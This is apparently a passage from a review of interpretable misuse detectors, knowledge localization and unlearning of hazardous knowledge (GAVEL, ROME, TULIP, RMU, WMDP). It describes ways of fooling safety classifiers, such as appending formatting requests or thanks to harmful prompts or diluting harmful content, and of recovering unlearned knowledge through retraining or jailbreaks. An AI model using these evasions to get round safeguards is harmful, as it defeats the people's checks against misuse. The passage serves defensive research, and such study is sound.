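The best argument for readable parts is that they can reveal what a detector has learned by mistake. Bricken and colleagues noticed that their classifier treated requests for academic formatting, such as a word limit and italic headings, as evidence that a prompt was harmless, because such requests were more common among the harmless prompts in their synthetic data. The researchers then made three altered versions of each of 300 harmful prompts, each ending in a different formatting request. Both the feature classifier and the classifier on raw activations classified almost all of the 900 altered prompts as harmless.

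Test scores would not have exposed this mistake. When the researchers removed the formatting feature and retrained the classifier, it did worse on most of the synthetic test sets because those sets contained the same coincidence, so a team that looked only at scores would have put the feature back.

The DeepMind team found a similar problem before its final comparison. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It separated them because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other formatting differences from the data. The correction also helped its linear probe, so the published comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution.

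Ordinary probes can also find such cues. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to discover that AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a period, while human texts tended to end with a space. They later reached the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and examining the highest-scoring tokens. The SAE's remaining advantages are ready-made tools for browsing features and the ability to separate cues that a single probe would blend together.

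Bricken and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that this separation matters. They also built an attack from the raw-activation classifier by looking at texts that activated the neurons it used most to predict harmlessness. Those texts often thanked the reader in advance. Adding thanks to harmful prompts fooled the classifiers far less often than adding formatting requests.

### Can a readable detector explain its decisions?

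A list of readable features explains a decision only if the decision depends on those features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a published probe and found that the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score, with the other 74% in the reconstruction error. Removing the 50 features selected to reproduce the probe's score changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the original activations. A description of those features would have seemed to explain the probe's decisions but left out most of what the probe used.

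The features can be hard to understand. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) lists the 25 features its method relied on most in Llama 3.1 8B. The top feature often responds to text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which seems relevant, but the second has no discernible pattern.

One way to avoid the first problem is to use the readable rule itself as the detector. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) turns each SAE feature into a yes-or-no value and combines a few of them with AND, OR, NOT and "exactly one of these". A rule might flag a text if feature A or feature B is active and feature C is not. Across 24 tasks, the rules used 3.8 features on average and were 80.49% accurate, compared with 81.66% for a probe that could use all 16,000 SAE features.

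The difference is small partly because the rules could use every layer and token, while the larger probe read only the last token at one layer. When Spanioli and David limited five-gate rules to the same information, the rules were 7.64 percentage points less accurate than the larger probe. The best probe on raw activations was more accurate than even the rules that could use every layer and token. A company can therefore have a detector whose every decision follows a visible rule, but it will probably miss more misuse or raise more false alarms. As with any probe, the detector also doesn't show that the guarded model itself uses the features the rule is built from.

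### Writing rules from small concepts

Readable concepts could also let a company change what it blocks without training a new detector each time. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) borrows this idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share written rules for recognizing attacks. It defines 23 small concepts, such as making a threat, creating content, or telling someone to click a link, and combines them into rules. For example, it flags a conversation as a tax scam if it involves both taxation and a threat.

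For each concept, the researchers generated about 300 short example texts and asked the guarded model to think about the concept while revising them. They recorded activations from the attention parts of several layers and used these, rather than SAE features, to train a small network to recognize all 23 concepts. While the model writes, the network detects which concepts are present, and the rules determine whether to raise an alarm. This adds less than 1% to the running time.

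Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse with synthetic conversations on Mistral 7B. GAVEL had an average AUC of 0.99 and flagged fewer than 1% of harmless conversations on related topics. A classifier trained directly on activations for each kind of misuse had an AUC of 0.97 and flagged an average of 7% of the harmless conversations. About half of that average came from phishing, where it flagged 35% of them.

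The comparison with text classifiers is less reliable because the paper's figures for Llama Guard 4 on conversations that reinforce delusions are inconsistent. Its balanced accuracy and false positive rate imply that it caught about 73% of cases, which would require an AUC of at least 0.72, but the paper gives 0.62. GPT-4, when told what to look for, matched GAVEL on undisguised misuse. When the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless talk, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that reinforce delusions, while GAVEL still caught over 85% of misuse in every category.

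GAVEL falsely flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a general collection of chatbot dialogues, compared with 0.8% of those from another collection. At the higher rate, ten million conversations would produce 880,000 false alarms.

Some of the rules are broad enough that they will likely flag legitimate content. The phishing rule applies when the model creates content and tells someone to click a link, which also describes many legitimate newsletters. The rule for election propaganda requires only content creation and electoral politics, so it could cover a student's essay on voting systems. Anyone who reads these rules can see the problem before running a test and can often correct it by adding a condition, but they could not do this with a list of several thousand probe weights.

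But a company can write a new rule immediately, without new labels, only if the existing concepts are sufficient. If a concept is missing, the company has to collect new examples and retrain the concept detector. Rozenfeld and colleagues also used 50 misuse conversations per category to set the detector's thresholds, so even their tests depended on examples of the misuse they wanted to catch.

Plain probes may not need many labels either. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding many negative examples, which are easy to collect, usually improved the results. They caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, so a handful of examples might not be enough for a subtle form of misuse.

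GAVEL was on the program at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, but SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes it as still a research project. Its designers haven't tested it against attackers who try to achieve the harmful result without activating the concepts in a rule.

### Is a probe interpretability at all?

Since plain probes have done so well, it matters whether they count as interpretability. One view is that a probe is ordinary supervised learning on convenient inputs. It uses the same logistic regression that people use to predict loan defaults, and it doesn't explain the model's reasoning. Companies often don't call it interpretability either. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that deployed systems use the same design under names such as moderation, monitoring or safeguards.

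The opposing view is that the inputs are convenient only because researchers learned how models represent information. Probes began as a diagnostic tool for that research. The research also found that many concepts correspond to directions in the activations, which helps explain why a linear probe can work. GAVEL, for example, improved detection by asking the model to think about a concept, a method that comes from earlier work on reading and steering representations.

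However, many of the practical choices came more from trial and error. The DeepMind team chose a layer for its harmful-intent probe by testing which worked best, and Anthropic's later probe reads all layers. In the Gemini work, an automated search tried many designs to find a good way to combine token scores. GAVEL's designers chose their concepts by thinking about how scams work rather than discovering them inside a model. Interpretability research gave developers good reasons to try probes, but a capable engineer could now build one with labeled data and a validation set.

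How much credit interpretability deserves depends on whether probes count as part of the field. If they are ordinary machine learning, the field can claim little credit for deployed probes, and the DeepMind comparison shows an outside method outperforming an interpretability method. If they are part of interpretability, the field has produced a safeguard that companies use, and the comparison was between two of its own methods.

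The two views also suggest different funding. On the first, money for detecting misuse should go to better labels, classifiers and attack testing, whether or not the people doing the work call themselves interpretability researchers. On the second, it could reasonably support studies of representations that lead to better probes. But even if probes count as interpretability, their success isn't evidence for SAEs or circuit analysis, which need evidence of their own. *EIS XIII* (2024) similarly argued that the illustrative examples in Anthropic's earlier SAE work had not yet shown SAEs to be competitive for finding and fixing safety problems.

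## Can hazardous knowledge be located inside a model?

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would also help prevent misuse of downloaded copies, which a monitor can't do. Developers can try to remove it by retraining the whole model, but this may damage much else that the model knows. Localization means identifying the layers, weights or features that carry a given piece of knowledge, and it could let developers change only those parts.

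Researchers have several ways to find the parts of a model that affect an answer, but most tests since 2023 have found that editing those parts works little better than editing others. The clearest exceptions come from work that distinguishes the steps that recall a fact from those that put it into words.

### Three ways to trace a fact

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the next word after "The Space Needle is in the city of".

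Causal tracing damages the input and then tests which internal part can repair the answer. Researchers first run the model normally and save its activations. They then add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001. Finally, they run the noised input again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the activations with the saved ones and let the remaining layers continue from there. The measure is

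tracing effect = *p*(Seattle | noise, one part restored) − *p*(Seattle | noise)

If restoring a part raises the probability to 0.462, the effect is 0.461, or half of the 0.922 drop caused by the noise. Repeating this for every token and layer produces a map of where the activations carry information about Seattle. The map is somewhat imprecise because researchers usually restore several neighboring layers at once.

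Causal tracing needs a separate run for every part it tests. Gradient attribution estimates the effects of all parts from a few runs. A gradient measures how much the output would change if an activation *a* changed by a tiny amount. Multiplying it by the actual difference between the normal and the corrupted activation gives

estimated effect = (*a*_corrupted − *a*_normal) × ∂*m*/∂*a*

where *m* is the output of interest, such as the probability of "Seattle". The estimate assumes that the output responds in a straight line. Suppose instead that *m* rises with *a* until both reach 1 and then stays at 1, and that *a* is normally 3 but 0 in the corrupted run. The gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although the corruption actually lowers *m* from 1 to 0. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*,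 use a common remedy, which averages the gradient along the path between the two inputs. In the example, the gradient is 1 over a third of the path, so the estimate becomes −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct. Other variants look for neurons or weights directly. *SIMU* (2025) describes one that adds up gradients for each neuron to estimate how much it contributes to remembering the text that developers want to remove.

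Circuit discovery looks for a network of connections instead of separate parts. A typical procedure disturbs each connection and keeps it if the output changes by more than a threshold. The goal is a small circuit that gives nearly the same output as the full model. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the circuit might contain layers that add information about Seattle at the word "Needle" and attention heads that carry it to the end of the sentence.

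### Why an important part may not hold the fact

Researchers usually use all three methods to measure effects on the model's output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) calls this output tracing and argues that it can lead researchers to edit the wrong part of the model. According to the paper, a model recalls a fact in at least two stages. During fact lookup, certain MLP layers add information about the subject to the activations, for example that the Space Needle is in Seattle. During attribute extraction, other components pick out the city and turn it into the next word.

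Disabling either stage removes "Seattle" from the answer. But disabling only extraction leaves the city in the activations, and the model may retrieve it by another route when given a multiple-choice question. The model also uses the extraction components for many other facts, so changing them can do more damage.

Output tracing can also miss a component that holds the fact. If two components can each supply "Seattle", disturbing one barely changes the answer, so testing one component at a time may miss both.

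In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the two stages by transplanting an activation vector between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned one copy on facts about invented authors and the other without the facts they wanted the model to forget. They gave the second copy a question about a missing fact and replaced one of its activation vectors with the first copy's. The second copy predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on its own, presumably because many are ordinary words, and all of them with the transplanted vector.

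The second copy had not been given these facts, so they must have come from the transplanted vector. The transplant worked from intermediate layers onward, and the layer where it began to work varied widely between inputs. This is more informative than success at the last layer, which is almost trivial because the vector there already determines the next word. The layers after the one where the transplant begins to work mostly express an answer the model has already formed.

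### Editing in the wrong place works anyway

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. Their main editing method was ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers, a choice based on average tracing results.

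They measured success as the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability:

rewrite score = (*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01 to 0.901 scores 0.9. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The correlation should have been positive if it were best to edit a fact where the model stores it. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

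Part of the reason is that ROME almost always succeeds. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. It is still surprising that ROME and a related method can change facts by editing layers 4 to 9, because tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Writing in a new answer also differs from removing the old one. Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit, including one that erases a fact. Tracing best predicted success for the edit most like tracing itself, which requires the model to give the right answer despite noise in the input. Even for that edit, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

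Nobody knows where GPT-J stores these facts, so the study compares tracing with editing success but cannot check either against the true location. The edits may succeed by adding a stronger signal for "Paris" while leaving the weights behind "Seattle" largely intact. That would be enough to correct an outdated fact, but not to remove a dangerous one.

### Targeting the lookup

Guo and colleagues tested whether editing the lookup stage removes a fact more thoroughly. They used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with two sets of facts. One set records which of three sports each of 1,567 athletes plays, and the other is CounterFact, which Hase and colleagues also used.

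For the facts about athletes, the researchers trained a probe at each layer to predict the athlete's sport and chose the layers where the probe's accuracy rose rapidly. This method would not work for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For that dataset, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the output, then the MLP layers that influence the answer through those components.

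They fine-tuned only the chosen layers to make the model give false answers about selected facts (16 or 64 in most tests) while preserving the other facts and general language ability. For comparison, they edited the same number of parameters in components chosen by output tracing or at random, and trained all MLP layers or the whole model.

They then checked whether the original answers returned. In one test, they asked multiple-choice questions, though they had made the edits using sentences for the model to complete. In another, they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Edits to the lookup layers held up best in both tests, with the original answers returning more slowly or not at all. Edits based on output tracing often did no better than training the whole model, which fits the doubts Hase and colleagues had raised.

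This is good evidence that understanding a mechanism can improve an edit. The comparison with other MLP layers makes it unlikely that the benefit came only from leaving the attention parts alone. But the researchers identified the lookup layers by hand, using earlier work on how models recall short facts. The athlete task also suits a probe unusually well, because it has only three possible answers.

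*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) later raised the same doubt about unlearning that Hase and colleagues had raised about editing. It examined whether it matters which parameters an unlearning method changes. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this work as finding that unlearning success is not causally related to targeting the parameters that localization methods select.

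### Planting knowledge in known weights

None of these studies had a known location of the knowledge to check its results against. Comparing two localization methods only measures whether they agree. Boglioni and colleagues therefore put knowledge into weights they had chosen in advance.

Researchers continued training two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different 5% of the weights, scattered at random through most of the model. Text about a group could change only that group's weights. They chose people for the models to forget from three groups and people to remember from the other three.

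After running an unlearning method, the researchers scored every weight by how much it had changed or how far the change reversed the earlier training. They measured localization by the AUC of these scores for ranking the weights of the groups to forget above all others, so 0.5 means the method singled out the right weights no better than chance.

They tested three methods:

- AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, edits early-to-middle MLP layers.
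- MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts where the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep differ.
- SimNPO trains the model to give unwanted answers a low probability, without trying to locate them.

For comparison, they added an "oracle", a simple unlearning method that is given the correct weights and changes only those. The table shows the results for email addresses on the 7B model. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

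| Method | Localization AUC | Tokens of forgotten addresses still predicted | Change in MMLU score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

MemFlex suppressed the addresses as well as the oracle did, but without singling out the weights that held them. The two differed after Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on details of other invented people. They then counted how many of 100 forgotten people's addresses the models leaked at least once in 200 attempts. AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many addresses recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and the oracle left the fewest.

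For phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as the oracle did, so an unlearning method can make knowledge hard to recover without finding the right weights. But SimNPO lowered the 7B model's MMLU score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Targeting the right weights seems to have made the knowledge harder to recover with little loss of other abilities.

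The experiment is a weaker test of methods that choose whole layers. The planted weights were scattered at random, so every layer that could receive them held about the same share, and no choice of layer could have been better than another. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within only the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had edited, and found it was no better there. This shows that the methods don't single out individual weights, but not whether choosing the right layer would help in an ordinary model, where knowledge may be distributed less evenly.

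### Maps that go out of date

An accurate map of where a model stores hazardous knowledge may become outdated during unlearning, because further training changes the model. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly extracted circuits from Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B during fine-tuning. The circuits changed substantially, even for a task the models already did well. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP layers.

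The researchers then tested whether the original circuit is a useful guide for training. They compared training only the 800 components of Mistral 7B that the circuit identified as important with training 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. On arithmetic, the circuit-guided version did better than training the whole model but had no substantial advantage over the random version. The benefit apparently came from changing fewer components, regardless of which ones.

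They also tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge, using questions from a benchmark called WMDP. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. After unlearning, the models' accuracy was 31.5% when all components could change, 28.4% when only randomly chosen components could, and 26.4% when only circuit-guided ones could. Random selection therefore achieved more than half of the improvement that circuit-guided selection achieved over training all components.

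Chen and colleagues say the advantage remains because biological knowledge depends mainly on MLP layers, whose circuits shift less. In the same test on a copying skill, which depends mainly on attention, circuit-guided and random selection scored within 0.3 points of each other. Their explanation is plausible, but a two-point difference on one benchmark is weak evidence that circuit guidance helped at all.

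Targeting the circuit found after fine-tuning worked better. The researchers first fine-tuned the model without restrictions and extracted its new circuit, then started again and trained only the components in that circuit. This clearly improved arithmetic. But a developer would have to complete the unrestricted fine-tuning to find the circuit, so the method is useful mainly as evidence that it can matter which components are trained.

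### A different place for each fact

A single location may also fail because different facts need different ones. TULIP, the method that Kim and colleagues built on their transplant experiment, chooses a layer for each answer token. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer to see which word they already favor. If "Seattle" becomes the top word at layer 18 and stays on top through the last layer, TULIP chooses layer 18. It then trains the model to reduce

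loss = ((*h*·*w*) / (‖*h*‖ ‖*w*‖))²

where *h* is the activation vector at that layer and *w* is the output vector for "Seattle". The loss is zero when the two are at right angles, so that *h* no longer favors "Seattle". Another term keeps activations on other text close to their original values.

Kim and colleagues compared the model after unlearning with one that had never learned the facts. Their score is the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models' answers, so a high score means the test found little evidence of a difference. When the task was to remove facts about 5% of the invented authors from Llama 3.1 8B, TULIP scored 0.89. The next best method, LUNAR, averaged 0.54, but its results varied greatly between runs.

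Experiments that changed only the layer give the best evidence that the layer matters. TULIP did worse when it used the same layer for every token and when the researchers moved its chosen layers earlier or later. RMU, an older method that normally works at one fixed layer, improved from 0.09 to 0.39 when it used TULIP's layers, although the researchers ran this comparison only once.

The chosen layer is where the answer becomes readable, and training can change any layer up to that point, so these results don't show that TULIP finds where the model stores a fact. The removal is also fragile in at least one respect, because rounding the model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, lowered TULIP's score from 0.89 to 0.30.

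Cheng and colleagues used circuits to predict which facts will be hard to remove. They first ran an unlearning method on a collection of facts about invented authors and identified the facts that it removed most and least easily. They extracted a circuit for each of these two groups and compared every other fact's circuit with both:

difficulty = (1 − *s*_easy) / ((1 − *s*_easy) + (1 − *s*_hard))

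Here *s* is the similarity between circuits. A fact whose circuit has a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.4 to the hard one scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so it should be fairly easy to remove.

The researchers checked these predictions against the results of four unlearning methods. The average unlearning score was 57.8 on the standard set of facts, 61.1 on a set predicted to be easy and 43.7 on a set predicted to be hard. Easy facts relied more on connections in early and middle layers, while hard ones relied on a more varied set, many of them closer to the output.

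The measure could help developers test unlearning methods on difficult cases. But it requires some unlearning runs to establish what counts as easy or hard, and it has not been checked against a known storage location. Developers could use a circuit to predict that a fact will be hard to remove and still not know which weights to change.

### From single facts to expertise

Most of these tests concern facts that fit into one sentence. Localization methods depend on this format because they track the probability of a particular answer. Some editing methods also depend on it. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) treats each piece of knowledge as a subject, a relation and an object, and edits MLP layers so that a sensitive subject leads to a neutral output, such as the end of the text.

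Much of the knowledge needed to build a weapon is procedural, such as the order of steps, how to recognize when one has gone wrong and what to change. No single word contains that knowledge, so it is unclear what a researcher should trace. If procedures behave more like the skills that Chen and colleagues studied than like facts, their circuits will also shift more during training.

Hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary science. Removing a model's knowledge of how to grow or handle microbes would make it less useful for making a pathogen, but also less useful for developing a vaccine.

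Even small invented examples show how hard it is to separate overlapping knowledge. Kim and colleagues tried to make models forget one contract between two companies while remembering other contracts that involved the same companies. On Llama 2 7B, TULIP scored 0.80, while the other five methods scored 0.25 or lower. Boglioni and colleagues found that some methods worked poorly when the model had to forget and remember details of the same type, so they always used different types, forgetting email addresses, for example, but remembering another kind of detail. This made the task easier than removing dangerous biology from a model that must still know other biology.

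TULIP's results on WMDP show a similar problem with real knowledge. It reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.7% to 37.0%, the largest drop among the methods tested but still well above guessing. The model's MMLU score also fell from 58.9% to 52.8%. On cybersecurity questions, TULIP reduced accuracy from 42.7% to 26.7% with almost no loss on MMLU, but SimNPO reduced it to 26.8% without locating the knowledge first, though it lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points.

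## Does removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model last?

Developers can also train a model until it stops answering dangerous questions, without first locating the knowledge in the model. The best-known method of this kind brings scores on such questions close to guessing, with little loss of general ability. But when researchers then train the model on a few hundred other facts, most of the lost accuracy comes back. Much of the knowledge must therefore have stayed in the weights.

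### A stand-in for dangerous knowledge

Publishing a test made of real weapons recipes would be irresponsible, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, collected questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Some cover a component or an early stage of something worse, such as research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, which is a step toward designing new ones. Specialists wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

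To test whether the public questions are a good stand-in for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to release. Zephyr 7B, an open model, was about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging, though it covers only one model and one unlearning method.

A low WMDP score is more informative than a high one. A model that doesn't know the components probably can't help much with a weapon, but a model that knows them all may still be unable to combine them into a working procedure. The biology part includes some troubleshooting knowledge, but picking one of four answers is very different from guiding someone through a failed experiment. The score also can't distinguish ignorance from confusion. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that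 always chose "A" would score 25%, the same as one that knew nothing and guessed.

### How RMU scrambles activations

The same paper introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains the model on two collections of text, one hazardous and one ordinary. The hazardous text is either the biology papers behind the WMDP questions or material about offensive hacking from GitHub. The ordinary text comes from Wikipedia. RMU never trains on the WMDP questions, so the benchmark tests whether forgetting carries over from the texts to the questions.

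Write *h*(*t*) for the activations at token *t* in one chosen layer, *h*₀(*t*) for the activations of the original model at the same place, and *u* for a random vector of length 1 that stays fixed throughout training. The loss has two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *cu*‖² over the hazardous text

retain loss = average of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

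The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text toward the same meaningless vector *cu*, whose length is *c*, which leaves little usable information for later layers. The retain loss keeps the activations on ordinary text near their original values. Li and colleagues first steered the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's knowledge, but found that the benefit came from making the activations longer, so a random direction worked equally well. RMU changes MLP weights in only three layers, the chosen layer and the two before it.

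The two parts conflict wherever both kinds of text produce the same activations. Suppose a vector *h*₀ occurs equally often in both. The total loss is then lowest at

*h* = (*cu* + α*h*₀) / (1 + α)

With α = 1,200, the value for Zephyr 7B, the vector moves only 1/1,201 of the way toward *cu*. To lower the forget loss further, the changed layers have to respond to signs that a text is hazardous. RMU therefore trains something like a detector into the model, which influences how long the unlearning lasts.

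The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU. The last three columns come from MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
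| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Zephyr's biology score fell from 38.7 points above guessing to 6.2, so about 84% of the measurable knowledge was gone. The best of three older methods only lowered the score to 43.8%, or 18.8 points above guessing, and also reduced the MMLU score by seven points.

The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but two of the three models fell to the level of random guessing on introductory virology, a subject close to the knowledge being removed and one a nursing student might need. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Wikipedia text, which doesn't specify exactly which biology RMU should keep. They left chemistry out of their unlearning experiments because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. They also propose that companies give approved researchers the original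 model and everyone else the unlearned one, much as Anthropic later released one model with two levels of safeguards.

### Turning down interpretable features

RMU does not produce a readable record of what it has removed. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous knowledge using SAE features that a person can inspect. They looked for features that were often active on hazardous biology text but rarely on ordinary text, for example on fewer than 1% of its tokens.

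One such feature in Gemma 2B, a small open model, responds to text about evolution, mutations and selective pressure. The researchers tested it on a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. To change the answer, they had to set the feature to a large negative value. At about −20, the model gave one particular wrong answer a probability above 99%.

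The model doesn't seem to have forgotten the fact. If it had, it should have had low confidence in all four options, but it had very high confidence in a wrong one. The effect also depended on the order of the options, and the model still answered correctly in 5 of the 24 possible orders.

Suppressing 10 to 20 features at once made the newer Gemma 2 2B fail a large share of the biology questions. At similar levels of unlearning, this harmed answers on unrelated subjects more than RMU did, but it harmed the prediction of ordinary web text less.

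A feature for mutations can also be active in a harmless text, and Farrell and colleagues turned it down wherever it appeared. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, added a check on the whole text first. Their method, dynamic guardrails, selects features whose squared strength is high on hazardous text relative to ordinary text. For each input it then computes

ρ = tokens with at least one selected feature active / all tokens

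The threshold for ρ is the value that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. If an input's ρ exceeds it, the method sets every selected feature to a large negative value at every token. Otherwise it leaves the model unchanged.

Muhamed and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B. They used only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the answer choices, so every score starts at 100%. For each method, they chose the setting that removed the most biology knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the model's original MMLU score.

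| Method | Hazardous biology questions still correct | Unrelated questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Features turned down wherever active | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Dynamic guardrails clearly beat RMU by intervening only on suspicious texts; without that restriction, the intervention lost to RMU. But the method is in effect a misuse monitor that confuses the model instead of refusing, and it has a monitor's weaknesses. By design, it interferes with about 5% of ordinary texts like those used to set the threshold, while Anthropic set its weapons probe to refuse 0.1% of chatbot conversations. Like the mean probe's score, ρ is an average over tokens, so the harmful passage in the invented 10,000-token prompt could raise it by at most one percentage point.

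Neither feature method changes the model's weights. Farrell and colleagues say the knowledge is still in the model, and suggest the approach for models that people can reach only over the internet. Muhamed and colleagues report that their method resists relearning better than methods that retrain the weights. That helps a company that hosts the model and lets customers fine-tune it, but it doesn't protect a downloaded copy, because people can run the copy without the autoencoder.

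### Deleted or only hidden?

An unlearned model may no longer contain a fact, or it may contain the fact and no longer express it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make this distinction exact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a second model, trained in a world where the year was 1949. If unlearning truly deletes the year, nobody could tell from the two sets of weights which model came from which world. In symbols,

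*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where θ stands for the trained weights, *U*(θ) for the weights after unlearning, *Y* for the true answer, and *I* for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Researchers can't calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a split. They take a set of facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and make a model unlearn all of them. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the remaining fifth. The retraining contains nothing about the test facts, so correct answers beyond guessing have to come from what the weights still held. The result is

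recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The experiments covered three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which makes hazardous text less probable while keeping ordinary text probable. For facts learned in the original training, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. In these runs, unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Harsher unlearning did no better. Even when RMU had reduced accuracy on other material to 25%, the model recovered most of the dates.

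The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returns, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 65% and the unlearned one 57.2%, a recovery rate of 88%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves 40 points for the original and 32.2 for the unlearned model, so the corrected rate is about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

The results were very different for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the other two methods had recovery rates below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so retraining recovered little. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove because they are stored more superficially. They tested only one such set of facts, but the contrast is a reason to distrust much of the evidence on unlearning. Many experiments, including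 those with TULIP, use details about invented people that researchers have just taught the model, whereas real hazardous knowledge comes from the original training.

The test also correctly detected hidden knowledge in a model that was certain to contain it. The researchers trained only the first half of the model's layers on birthdays, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them. The model's accuracy on the withheld birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

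Failing to recover knowledge is weaker evidence than recovering it, because a removal method could hide each fact in a different way, and retraining on some facts might then not reveal the others. The test also needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as writing exploits.

Li and colleagues had already seen a similar weakness in RMU. When they trained a 7B model on hacking texts after applying RMU, its cybersecurity score recovered. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge had only been hidden, since the model may have relearned it from the texts, but either way someone with a downloaded copy can restore the capability. They concluded that RMU doesn't protect models whose weights are public. They had designed it for hosted models, where the company can apply it again after a customer's fine-tuning.

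A hosted model that still contains hazardous knowledge could be safe as long as no prompt brings that knowledge out. In a small test by Li and colleagues, an automated attack extracted the answers to two questions from the original Yi 34B within 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. However, Deeb and Roger cite later work in which handwritten jailbreaks recovered hazardous information from RMU models. RMU therefore looks like an additional obstacle for attackers, comparable to training a model to refuse, and much weaker protection than deletion would be.

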